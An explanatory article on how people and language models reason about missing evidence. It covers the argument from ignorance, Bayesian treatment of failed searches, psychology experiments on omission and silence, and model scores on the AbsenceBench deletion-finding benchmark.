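# How well language models reason about missing evidence

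## When missing evidence is informative

Missing evidence is sometimes evidence itself. The standard example comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's detective story *Silver Blaze* (1892), in which a racehorse vanishes from its stable during the night and its trainer is found dead on the moor. Sherlock Holmes finds it curious that the stable dog did nothing. Someone had led the horse out, yet the dog had not barked enough to wake the two lads in the loft. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor well, and suspicion shifts from a stranger to the trainer.

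The dog's silence is evidence against a stranger only because the dog was there, it would have barked at a stranger, and the lads would have heard it. If someone had drugged the dog, as the trainer drugged his stable-boy, its silence would have been just as likely with a stranger as with a friend. An *informative absence* is missing evidence that should change one's belief in a hypothesis, because the evidence would probably have appeared if the hypothesis were true.

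People now give language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, a good deal of work that depends on reasoning about what is missing. A model that reviews a contract has to notice a missing clause. A model that searches a company's files for complaints and finds none has to judge whether nobody complained or the complaints are in another folder. To handle missing evidence well, a model must notice a gap, tell whether it means "no" or "unknown", decline to answer or ask when it should, work well with incomplete material, and report honestly what it did not check. Judging whether a model's answer is right requires an account of how strongly a gap in the evidence supports a conclusion, which philosophers and psychologists worked out before today's models existed.

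### The argument from ignorance

An *argument from ignorance* is an inference from "there is no evidence that P" to "P is false", or from "there is no evidence against P" to "P is true". The name goes back to John Locke, who meant something narrower by it. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), he listed four kinds of argument that people use to win assent, and gave the name *argumentum ad ignorantiam* to the demand that an opponent either accept the proof on offer or produce a better one. He thought this brought nobody closer to the truth. "I may be ignorant, and not be able to produce a better," he wrote, but that makes the other man's opinion no truer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* points out that the ignorance in Locke's version is comparative, since the opponent may have evidence, but none better than the proponent's. Locke did not call this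 argument a fallacy. Later writers did, but they were referring to the inference from missing evidence that the name covers today.

Textbooks condemn the argument from ignorance because they hold it to the standard of deduction, under which the premises of a good argument make its conclusion certain. Hinton (2018) gives the definition by the logicians Irving Copi and Carl Cohen as an example. A lack of evidence against a proposition can never deductively prove it true, so every such argument fails on their definition. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019), a study of how archaeologists reason, quotes an earlier statement by Copi that allows one exception, the court of law, with its presumption of innocence. Hinton contrasts Copi and Cohen's definition with a looser use of the term, for defeasible reasoning, which supports a conclusion that later information may overturn. An argument from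 ignorance may be good if it is meant in this second way.

*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. Both are arguments from ignorance, which infer a claim from a lack of evidence against it. Their shared form can't explain why the ghost argument is absurd while scientists routinely accept arguments like the one about the drug. A better explanation is that drug trials look for side effects and would probably find the common ones, whereas it is hard to say what search would have disproved ghosts. Hahn and her colleagues therefore use probabilities to measure the strength of an argument from ignorance, and they also tested how convincing people find such arguments.

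### A search that finds nothing

The calculation needs two properties of the search. Its *detection rate* is the probability that it reports a problem when there is one. Its *false alarm rate* is the probability that it reports a problem when there is none. Let H be the hypothesis that a piece of work contains a defect, and let N be the event that the search reports nothing. Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates the probability of a hypothesis before an observation to its probability afterwards, gives

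P(H | N) = P(N | H) × P(H) / P(N)

where P(H | N) is the probability of H given N. The same rule holds for the opposite hypothesis:

P(not-H | N) = P(N | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(N)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(N) and leaves a statement about odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds after = odds before × P(N | H) / P(N | not-H)

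The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A search misses a real defect with probability 1 − detection rate, and it passes sound work with probability 1 − false alarm rate. So

odds after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

Suppose 20% of pieces of work have a defect, so the prior odds are 0.25, and the false alarm rate is 5%. If a thorough search with a 90% detection rate finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The odds fall to about 0.026, and the probability of a defect falls to about 2.6%. If a careless search with a 10% detection rate finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, and the probability falls only to about 19.1%.

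Counting cases gives the same figures. Among 1,000 pieces of work, 200 have a defect and 800 do not. Both searches report "no defects found" for 760 of the sound pieces. The thorough search also gives that report for 20 defective pieces, so 20 of its 780 clean reports are wrong. The careless search gives it for 180 defective pieces, so 180 of its 940 clean reports are wrong.

Doctors call this fraction the negative likelihood ratio of a medical test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives it as (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, where sensitivity is the detection rate and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. It runs from 0, where a negative result excludes the disease, to 1, where a negative result has no diagnostic value. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* notes that the ratio does not depend on how common the disease is. A doctor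 can therefore use the same ratio for different groups of patients and change only the prior odds.

A missing observation has to count against a hypothesis whenever the observation itself would have counted in its favour. This follows from an identity. The probability of H before the search equals the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is:

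P(H) = P(H | report) × P(report) + P(H | N) × P(N)

If finding a report would raise the probability of a claim, then finding none must lower it, because the average over both outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the starting probability. The size of the drop depends on how often the search produces a report.

| Detection rate | Chance of a report | Probability of a defect after a report | Probability of a defect after finding nothing |
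|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 81.8% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 6% | 33.3% | 19.1% |

A report from the careless search would raise the probability by 13 percentage points, but only 6 searches in 100 produce one. The other 94 each lower the probability by less than one point, because their total drop must equal the total rise from the 6.

If the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, the ratio is 1 and finding nothing leaves the odds of a defect unchanged. If the detection rate is lower, finding nothing makes a defect more probable. If the detection rate is 100%, finding nothing reduces the odds to zero, whatever they were before. This is the only case in which the argument from ignorance meets the textbooks' deductive standard.

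### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

This conflicts with the familiar motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who conclude that there is no intelligent life on other planets because we have seen no sign of it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it in 2002 about the weapons of mass destruction that inspectors had failed to find in Iraq. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) argues that the motto is false in many ordinary cases.

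Stephens reads "absence of evidence" as a failed search, and "evidence of absence" as an observation that lowers the probability that the thing sought exists. His argument assumes that the searcher is not already certain that the thing exists, that she takes into account everything she knows, and that the evidence is genuine, meaning that it is more probable if the thing exists than if it does not (the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate). Failing to find genuine evidence is therefore more probable if the thing does not exist, so the failure lowers the probability that it does.

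Stephens has a good example of why it matters to use everything one knows. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying in the cabin, the snow will be smooth whether a bear came or not, so the lack of tracks is no longer evidence of whether one visited.

Stephens acknowledges that the result is modest. It gives the direction of the change but not the size. It does not settle what to believe overall, since there may be plenty of other evidence. The motto is also correct if meant deductively, because a failed search does not entail that there was nothing to find. The caveat about size matters most in practice. The argument holds whether the probability falls from 20% to 19.1% or to 2.6%, so someone who repeats the motto after a careless search is wrong by less than one percentage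 point.

The motto is still useful in statistics. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, complains that many biologists take a statistically non-significant result as evidence of no effect. The conventional analysis cannot provide such evidence because it rests on the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. A p-value can only be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Halsey recommends other tools, including likelihood ratios. The odds rule shows how much the choice can matter. A study's statistical power is its detection rate for an effect of a given size, and its significance threshold is its false alarm rate. With the usual threshold of 5%, a non-significant result multiplies the odds of such an effect by 0.84 if the study has 20% power, and by 0.05 if it has 95% power.

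### Looking, showing and recording

Missing evidence is informative only if someone looked for it. Stephens gives the example of a drug that nobody has investigated for harmful side effects. The lack of evidence of harm is then not even slight evidence that the drug is harmless. A search that never took place has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of zero, so the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is exactly 1.

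The missing evidence must also be of a kind that a search would have found if it existed. According to Wallach, archaeologists argue freely from absence, a practice palaeontologists and historians distrust, because settled people leave behind many durable, recognisable objects. In the early 1930s the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell in Palestine, which scholars generally took for the biblical city of Ai. She found remains from earlier and later periods but almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and this convinced many scholars that the events at Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened. A larger excavation thirty years later confirmed her finding. A few sherds that might have come from the missing periods did turn up, but archaeologists treated them as strays.

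To quantify the contrast, Wallach assumes that a careful excavation has an 80% chance of detecting a trace that is there, and that an uninhabited site has a 10% chance of containing a stray object from the period. Finding nothing then divides the odds that people lived there by nearly 5. For a survey in which archaeologists only walk over the surface, with a detection probability of 20%, the odds are divided by about 1.2. For rare fossils, with a detection probability of 10%, they are divided by 1.1, so missing fossils are weak evidence that a species died out. The coelacanth, for example, disappears from the fossil record 66 million years ago, and scientists considered it extinct until people found it alive in the twentieth century. Even a strong negative result applies only to the ground that someone dug. For years the lack of older remains at many American sites supported the view that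 people reached the continent about 13,500 years ago, but finds at other sites later challenged it.

Evidence that reaches the reader through a record can be lost at several stages. Wallach quotes the historian David Henige's list: someone has to witness the event and write it down, the document has to survive, and then someone has to find it and understand it. If each of these five stages succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed only 33% of the time, and the silence of the documents cuts the odds of the event by no more than a third. An argument from silence can be much stronger than this, as Wallach notes from an analysis by the philosopher Timothy McGrew. Its strength grows without limit as the probability of a mention, given that the event took place, approaches 100%, though historical texts seldom come near that.

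The philosopher Douglas Walton's name for the favourable case is *epistemic closure*: the condition that a source would contain a fact if the fact were true, so that its silence counts against the fact. The related word *coverage* stands for how much of the relevant ground a record, list or search takes in. Walton's example, which Hahn and colleagues retell, is a railway timetable. A traveller wants to know whether the 13:00 from London King's Cross to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable does not list Hatfield, and the traveller can conclude that the train does not stop there, because a timetable lists all the stops. (Designers of databases build in the same idea as the closed-world assumption.)

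Closure comes in degrees, as in Hahn and colleagues' example of a staff picnic. Asked whether Smith is coming, the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This answer is uninformative if nobody has replied yet, but if everybody has replied, it means Smith is coming. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. Suppose Smith is as likely to come as not, and half the staff have replied, whatever their plans. The organiser's inbox then has a 50% detection rate for refusals and a false alarm rate of zero, so the absence of a refusal from Smith raises the probability that he will come from 50% to 67%.

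Some arguments from ignorance are acceptable without closure. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* makes this point against accounts that rely entirely on the principle "if p were true, then p would be known to be true". The clearest case is the presumption of innocence. A court can acquit for lack of proof without believing that guilt, if real, would have been discovered. It is following a rule about how to act under uncertainty, which is separate from how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

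### Having no reason to believe something

Sometimes the missing evidence is something specific, such as a bark or a potsherd. People also draw conclusions from having no good reason to believe something. For example, they leave a fan on overnight because they have met no good reason to think it is dangerous. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) give this example and object that standard Bayesian theory has "no canonical mechanism" for updating on an absence of relevant evidence. The theory describes how to respond to an observation, and it is not obvious what has been observed in this case.

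Eva and Hartmann answer by treating the lack of a reason as a fact about the reasoner. Let F be the proposition "I have not yet found a good argument for H", and suppose the reasoner is unsure how many good arguments for H exist, including undiscovered ones. They assume that the more good arguments there are, the more probable H is and the less likely the reasoner is to have found none. They also assume that F bears on H only through this number, so someone who knew that there were exactly ten good arguments would learn nothing more about H from having found none of them. From these assumptions, they prove that F lowers the probability of H. The proof requires only that the reasoner consider at least two different numbers possible, and that the difference between them affect both the probability of H and the chance of finding an argument. It adapts an earlier result about scientific theories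 to which no one has found an alternative.

Suppose, for example, that there are either no good arguments for H or three, with equal probability, and that H is 20% likely if there are none and 80% likely if there are three. The overall probability of H is then 50%. If three arguments exist and a well-read person would have a 40% chance of missing them all, finding none lowers that person's probability for H to 37%. Someone who has barely looked into the matter would have a 95% chance of missing them all, so finding none lowers their probability only to 49%. The odds rule gives these figures if we treat the reading as a search.

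The argument works just as well in reverse. Someone who has met no good argument for God's existence may have met no good argument against it either, and by the same theorem that would be a reason to believe. Eva and Hartmann accept this as a strong restriction, since someone who counts only one of the two absences is generally guilty of "selective epistemic vision". They defend the inference for special cases in which a reasoner has views about possible arguments for H but none about possible arguments against it. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought that claims of existence are always like this. In his view, to "prove" that there are no green goblins is normally just to observe that there is no good reason to suppose there are any.

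The theorem therefore applies more narrowly than the paper's title suggests, but the odds rule suggests what to do outside the special cases. A reasoner who has looked for evidence for and against a claim and found neither should update on both failures, and the result depends on which search was more likely to succeed. For example, the two failures together count against the existence of goblins. If goblins existed, someone would probably have found one by now, but hardly anyone would expect to find separate evidence of their non-existence even if there are none.

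### Terms for language models

A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by predicting one short piece of text at a time. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, which may include instructions and documents as well as the user's question. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as files, searches and code. An *LLM judge* (LLM stands for "large language model") is a language model that checks or grades text, often another model's.

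## How people reason from what is missing

Bayes' rule specifies how much missing evidence should change a belief. Psychologists have tested whether people roughly follow it, usually by describing a situation in which some evidence is missing and asking how likely a claim now is. People do this fairly well, but they do much worse when nobody has told them that anything is missing.

### Failing to remember

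In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) describe a man who was sure he had never shaken Richard Nixon's hand, because "it's not something that one would forget". He would have had less reason to be sure he had never shaken hands with an undersecretary in the diplomatic corps, because he could more easily have forgotten it.

In one test of this kind of inference, 14 undergraduates read ten short scenarios and rated how likely some event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, someone had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely it was that she had ever seen a robin. In other versions, she did not remember seeing a robin, and she knew either a lot or very little about birds.

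Across the scenarios, the average rating was 1.26 when the students knew nothing about the person's memory, and −0.78 when the person could not remember the event. An expert's failure to remember counted for much more (an average rating of −1.46) than a novice's (−0.10). Failure to remember lowered ratings by 3.36 points for memorable events, such as seeing a robin, but by only 0.71 for less memorable ones, such as seeing a wren. Both patterns follow from the odds rule, since experts are more likely to remember facts in their field and everyone is more likely to remember a striking event.

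It is less clear how people judge whether a memory is complete enough for this inference. Gentner and Collins suspected that people go by how many similar facts come to mind, but a second experiment with another 14 students ruled this out.

### Dialogues about drugs and ghosts

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) asked participants to read dialogues in which one person argued a point to another, such as whether a drug has side effects, and to rate how convincing the argument was. The argument was either positive (the drug is toxic because someone observed a toxic effect) or negative (it is not toxic because nobody did). It rested on one study or on fifty, and the listener began with a weaker or a stronger belief in the conclusion. As the Bayesian account predicted, participants found an argument more convincing when it was positive, when it rested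 on more studies, and when the listener's prior belief was stronger.

The prediction that positive arguments are more convincing holds only for some tests and some prior odds. Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as not, and a trial detects 70% of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the trial reports a toxic effect, the probability that the drug is toxic is 93%. If it reports nothing, the probability that the drug is safe is only 76%. At even prior odds, the positive argument is stronger whenever the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate and the test misses real effects more often than it raises false alarms. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical and psychological tests meet these two conditions. But if only 20% of drugs are toxic, the same trial makes the positive conclusion 78% likely and the negative one 93% likely, so it would be a mistake to find the positive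 argument more convincing.

Hahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. They used four new topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial, and varied the source of the evidence instead of the number of studies. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, scored 5.58, and those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television interview, scored 3.21. The other two differences were statistically significant but much smaller. Positive arguments scored 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while arguments scored 4.47 when the prior belief was stronger and 4.32 when it was weaker. The experiment therefore supports the Bayesian predictions about the direction of the effects more than those about their size. According to *Rational argument, rational inference*, a later review, the strictest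 test is to fix the numerical predictions in advance, for example by asking participants for their own probabilities.

The textbook argument about ghosts concludes that they exist because there is no evidence against them, whereas the drug argument concludes that there are no side effects because there is no evidence of any. Perhaps only the ghost form is a fallacy. Hahn and colleagues tested this with 72 undergraduates and four sources that differ in epistemic closure: a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable.

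Arguments of the ghost form scored 3.36 on average, which is significantly above zero, but this is weak evidence because the scale had no ratings below zero. The library catalogue results are better evidence. Participants gave 6.16 to the ghost form, which argued that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue does not show that it isn't. They gave only 4.0 to the argument that the book is not on the shelf because the catalogue does not show that it is. The ghost form scored lower for two of the other sources, and there was no significant difference for the newspaper archive. So neither form is always a fallacy. Closure is a plausible reason for the differences, but participants were not asked how complete they thought each source was.

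### The teacher who praises punctuality

Suppose James applies to study mathematics at university, and his maths teacher's reference says only that he is punctual and polite. These are good qualities, but most readers would think less of James. This looks like a problem for Bayesian theory, in which evidence in favour of a claim cannot make the claim less probable.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained such cases by what people expect of a cooperative speaker. His maxim of quantity begins, "Make your contribution as informative as is required." The teacher must know how good James is at maths and would presumably mention it if it helped James, so the reader concludes that the teacher means something he is reluctant to write down.

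In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) treat faint praise as a hidden argument from ignorance. A referee writing about James can say that he is good at maths, say that he isn't, or not mention maths. If referees are more likely to leave maths out when a candidate is poor at it than when he is good at it, the omission should lower the reader's opinion of James.

For example, suppose a reader starts out 60% confident that James is good at maths. His teacher would mention it 80% of the time if he is, and would admit it only 20% of the time if he isn't. Silence therefore has a probability of 20% if he is good and 80% if he isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the reader's confidence falls to 27%. A tutor who hardly knows James might mention talent 10% of the time if he has it and a lack of it 5% of the time if he doesn't, so the tutor's silence lowers confidence only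 to about 59%. A hostile referee would mention talent 20% of the time and weakness 80% of the time, so the referee's silence raises confidence to 86%.

In the experiment, 95 Cardiff undergraduates read a fictional application from a student called James and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. They then read a reference and rated him again. One group read a reference from his maths teacher, which said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. A second group read the same remark from a tutor who met him once a term. A third group read the teacher's praise of his mathematical ability and then the remark about punctuality.

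The remark lowered the ratings when it was all the teacher wrote, but raised them when it followed the praise. This counts against the idea that people average each new piece of evidence with their current opinion, because averaging in weak praise would have lowered a high opinion. The tutor's remark had no reliable effect, although the difference between tutor and teacher was significant only on a one-sided test.

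Participants also estimated how likely their referee was to say that James was good at mathematics, say that he was not, or leave it out, both if he was a good mathematician and if he was not. Of the 62 people who read only the weak remark and gave estimates, four gave estimates that implied the omission should not count against James, and none of the four lowered their rating. Across all 62, the correlation between people's actual ratings and those predicted by applying Bayes' rule to their estimates was 0.43. Harris and colleagues consider this a good fit because the model had no free parameters, but it leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. One possible reason is that the estimates were about James's mathematical ability, while the ratings were about whether he should get a place.

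A rival explanation, from McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), is that people expect the argument for a claim to meet a minimum standard, and turn against the claim if it falls short. Harris and colleagues prefer their own account because it is simpler, needing no standard beyond Bayes' rule, but their experiment does not decide between the two.

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, studied how people interpret a refusal to answer a question. In their model, a speaker stays silent when they know the truth is unwelcome and have reason not to lie. In the study, 325 people read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. Readers took the silence as evidence against whatever the politician would have liked to say. The effect was stronger when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and when the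 question was asked in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street. Using assumptions from a separate group of 49 people, the model predicted 98% of the variance in average ratings across the eight dialogues.

The model fitted their other study, which had 185 participants, less well. In that study's scenario, Keith would not say whether his colleague Carl had committed some misdemeanour. When Keith was Carl's friend, people interpreted his silence as the model predicts. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the model predicted that his silence would help Carl most if they worked together every day, or if the question came at an official inquiry. Instead, it helped more if Keith rarely saw Carl at work, or if the question came at a party. Keith might have kept quiet out of loyalty to a colleague, but Young and colleagues could not reproduce this pattern by adding loyalty to the model.

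### Accidents and filters

In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) examined how people decide whether an event they have not observed never happens or is possible but has not happened yet. By Bayes' rule, the choice depends on how improbable the absence would be if the event were possible.

Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 20 birds in a wood and none was a woodpecker. If woodpeckers make up 20% of the birds in any wood where they live, she had about a 1% chance of missing them in a wood that has them, so seeing none multiplies the odds that the wood has no woodpeckers by about 87. If they make up 2%, that chance is 67%, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. In two experiments, Hsu and colleagues varied how expected an absence was and asked people what pattern they saw in the data. People treated some absences as coincidences and others as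 meaningful, which was consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

Evidence can also be missing because of how someone chose the sample. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) asked 100 undergraduates to imagine they were scientists on an unexplored island. All saw 20 small birds with "plaxium blood", an invented property. Some were told that the team had time to sample only small birds, and others that it had kept only animals that tested positive for plaxium blood. The students then judged whether other animals, from a pigeon to a lizard, also had it.

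In the first case, the sample could not have contained a lizard, so the absence of lizards isn't evidence either way. In the second case, a lizard with plaxium blood could have been in the sample, so its absence is evidence that lizards don't have it. The students recognized this difference and extended the property to other animals less readily in the second case. The same effect appeared in three further experiments. People can therefore draw different conclusions from the same data when they are given different explanations for what is missing.

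### Objections to the Bayesian account

Several philosophers of argument, including Walton, object that it is often impossible to assign exact probabilities to premises. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, answer that probabilities exist to express uncertainty and need only be as precise as the problem requires. A reasoner can use five rough values from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", or a range, and check whether the conclusion changes. This seems right for failed searches. In the earlier example of a search for defects, lowering the detection rate from 90% to 80% raises the chance of a defect after a clean report from 2.6% to 5%, so the work is probably sound at either rate.

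A second worry is that people start from different beliefs, so an argument can convince one person and not another. Hahn and Oaksford think this is appropriate, and point out that two such people can still agree about how strong the argument is. If the search with the 90% detection rate finds nothing, someone who thought a defect was 20% likely ends at 2.6%, and someone who thought it was 80% likely ends at about 30%. Both have divided their odds of a defect by 9.5. With enough evidence their beliefs will converge, unless one of them was completely certain at the start.

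Critics also complain that the theory cannot represent total ignorance. For example, an urn might hold white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, with half of the coloured balls red and half blue. Someone who knows nothing more might give white a probability of 1/2 (white or coloured) or 1/3 (white, red or blue). Hahn and Oaksford reply that total ignorance is impossible for a rational person, because any belief about one description of the urn implies beliefs about the others. They add that drawing balls will soon correct either starting point. This second reply helps less after a single failed search that won't be repeated. The likelihood ratio still shows how much that search should change the odds, but the final probability will depend on an arbitrary starting point.

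Other theorists say the ghost argument breaks a rule of debate. In their view, whoever claims that ghosts exist has to give a reason, and "nobody has disproved it" shifts the burden of proof to the other side. Hahn and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the argument is bad. Missing evidence is sometimes an adequate reason, and a speaker who gives an adequate reason has not shifted the burden. They attribute the argument's weakness to the low prior probability that ghosts exist, as well as the lack of any good search for them. *Rational argument, rational inference* treats the two approaches as complementary, since a debate can go wrong because the evidence is weak or because one party refuses to let the other speak.

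### Failing to notice

Most of these experiments told participants what was missing. The dialogue stated that nobody had observed a toxic effect, or that the politician ignored the question. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to notice for themselves that something is missing, and they are bad at it.

Learning from a feature that is present is easier than learning from one that is absent. Psychologists call this the *feature-positive effect*, and they first found it in animals. If a pigeon gets food for pecking a lighted key only when the key has a black dot on it, the pigeon soon learns the rule. If the food comes only when the dot is missing, the pigeon usually goes on pecking whether the dot is there or not. Adults show the effect too. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, people learning to tell cards with letters apart needed significantly fewer trials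 when the clue was the presence of a pair of matching letters than when it was the absence of one.

Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom version in which students see pairs of numbers, choose the "correct" one and find out immediately whether they were right. The vast majority find the rule within ten trials when the correct number has a certain feature, but almost none find it in twenty when the correct number is the one without that feature, even though the pairs are identical. One conjecture is that this bias is useful because most things are absent most of the time, so a presence usually carries more information. The bias fails when the absence is the rare event.

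People also overlook missing information when they judge products, which consumer psychologists call *omission neglect*. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) gave 171 undergraduates comments on four attributes of a bicycle. Some read about cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and others read about components, warranty, weight and ride. Both groups then listed the attributes they considered most important in any bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four attributes they had read about and 1.23 of the four that the other group had read about. Because students were assigned to the groups at random, the attributes themselves can't explain the difference, which shows that the description influenced which attributes students considered important.

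As a result, people are too confident. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras judged a camera about as favourably and confidently after reading a few good things about it as after reading many. Their judgements became more moderate only when something made them aware that important information was missing.

Several conditions reduce the neglect:

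- Expertise helps. The students who knew most about bicycles named 2.22 of the attributes they had read about and 1.78 of the others, a difference that was not significant. There were only 18 of them, however, so the experiment cannot show that experts are immune.
- It helps to decide what matters before reading the description, as Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found in a later experiment.
- In another of their experiments, it helped to see a second product with different attributes, because the second description shows what the first leaves out.
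- Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people are more sensitive to missing information when they think in concrete instead of abstract terms.

Noticing that information is missing may not prevent overconfidence. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) write in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that consumers who notice a gap often fill it with a guess, which then makes them feel more certain than they should.

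The reference letter seems to be an exception, since the students noticed without being told that it left out James's mathematical ability. One complained that the teacher "left out lots of information about his ability". But the students had just rated an application to study mathematics, so they already knew what the letter ought to contain. Someone who reads a contract or a doctor's notes without such an expectation has nothing to compare the text with.

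Noticing unprompted that something is missing is a different skill from judging its importance once someone has pointed it out. A reader who overlooks a missing clause won't revise their estimate, even if they would have judged the clause's importance well. Similarly, a question that tells a language model what is missing can test only its judgment. To test whether the model notices an absence, the examiner has to remove something without hinting at what it was.

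## Finding deletions with the original at hand

A gap is easiest to find when the complete text is available, because the reader only has to compare the two versions carefully and doesn't need to know what the text ought to contain. Anyone who lets a language model edit a document may have to make this comparison, because models lose content as they edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured how documents deteriorate over repeated edits. Deletions accounted for 70–73% of the damage by two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, and 22–27% of the damage by the stronger Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

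The benchmark *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find deletions when they have both the original and the edited version.

### How the test works

Each item starts with a document divided into lines. A program removes about 10% of the lines at random. The model receives the original and the shortened copy and is asked to list only the missing lines. For poems, the prompt describes a student who is reciting from memory and may have skipped some lines.

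There are 4,302 items of three kinds:

- The poems have between 100 and 1,000 lines.
- The number sequences start from a random number below 10,000 and use steps of 1, 4, 7 or 13. Some ascend, some descend and some are in random order.
- The code changes come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each is a "diff", a list of the lines that a programmer added to or removed from a program, with some unchanged lines around them for context. Only added or removed lines can go missing.

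An item is about 5,000 tokens long on average, counting both versions. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that models read and write.)

In a very small test item, the original might be 117, 121, 125, 129, 133, 137 and the copy 117, 125, 129, 133, 137. The correct answer is 121, which is missing from the copy.

A model can go wrong by leaving out a missing line or by listing a line that is still there, and the score has to penalise both. *Recall* is the fraction of the missing lines that the model lists, which is its detection rate. *Precision* is the fraction of the listed lines that really are missing. The *F1 score* combines the two:

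F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10 lines of a 100-line poem are missing and a model lists 12 lines, 8 of them correctly, its recall is 80%, its precision is 67%, and its F1 score is 73%. A model that repeated the whole original would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, for an F1 score of 18%. Fu and colleagues add up the hits and errors across all items of one kind before calculating the score, so an item with many missing lines counts for more than one with few.

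### The scores of 2025

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, running two of them with and without a reasoning mode. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for some of these models.

| Model | Average | Code changes | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
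| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 29.0 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 31.3 | 45.0 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 38.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

The best average score was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes. Mixtral would have scored higher on the poems by repeating the original. Fu and colleagues ran each test only once because of the cost, so differences of a point or two mean little.

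Reasoning raised the average score of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.6 points and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 2.7, but the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the item itself contained. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing out the document again, perhaps several times, to compare the versions.

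Length explains some of the difficulty with poems, where scores fell as the poems got longer. It doesn't explain the low scores on code changes, which were much shorter than the poems on average and whose scores hardly varied with length. Models also don't seem to have general trouble reading diffs, since the leading models performed strongly on *Diff-XYZ* (2025), a benchmark of other tasks with code diffs.

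Fu and colleagues varied the fraction of deleted lines between 0 and 50% and found that models scored worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Their explanation is that a high deletion rate produces long runs of missing lines. A model that has found the start of a run can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that wasn't deleted, but when single deletions are scattered, it has to stop and start again each time.

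The scoring may also explain part of this. Suppose a model always lists 90% of the missing lines and 2% of the surviving ones. In a 500-line poem with half its lines deleted, it lists 225 missing lines and 5 surviving ones, for an F1 score of 94%. If only 10 lines are missing, it lists 9 of them and about 10 surviving lines, and its score drops to 63%. The model is just as good at telling missing lines from surviving ones, but the surviving lines now far outnumber the missing ones. In practice, too, a larger share of a model's warnings will be false when a document has lost very little.

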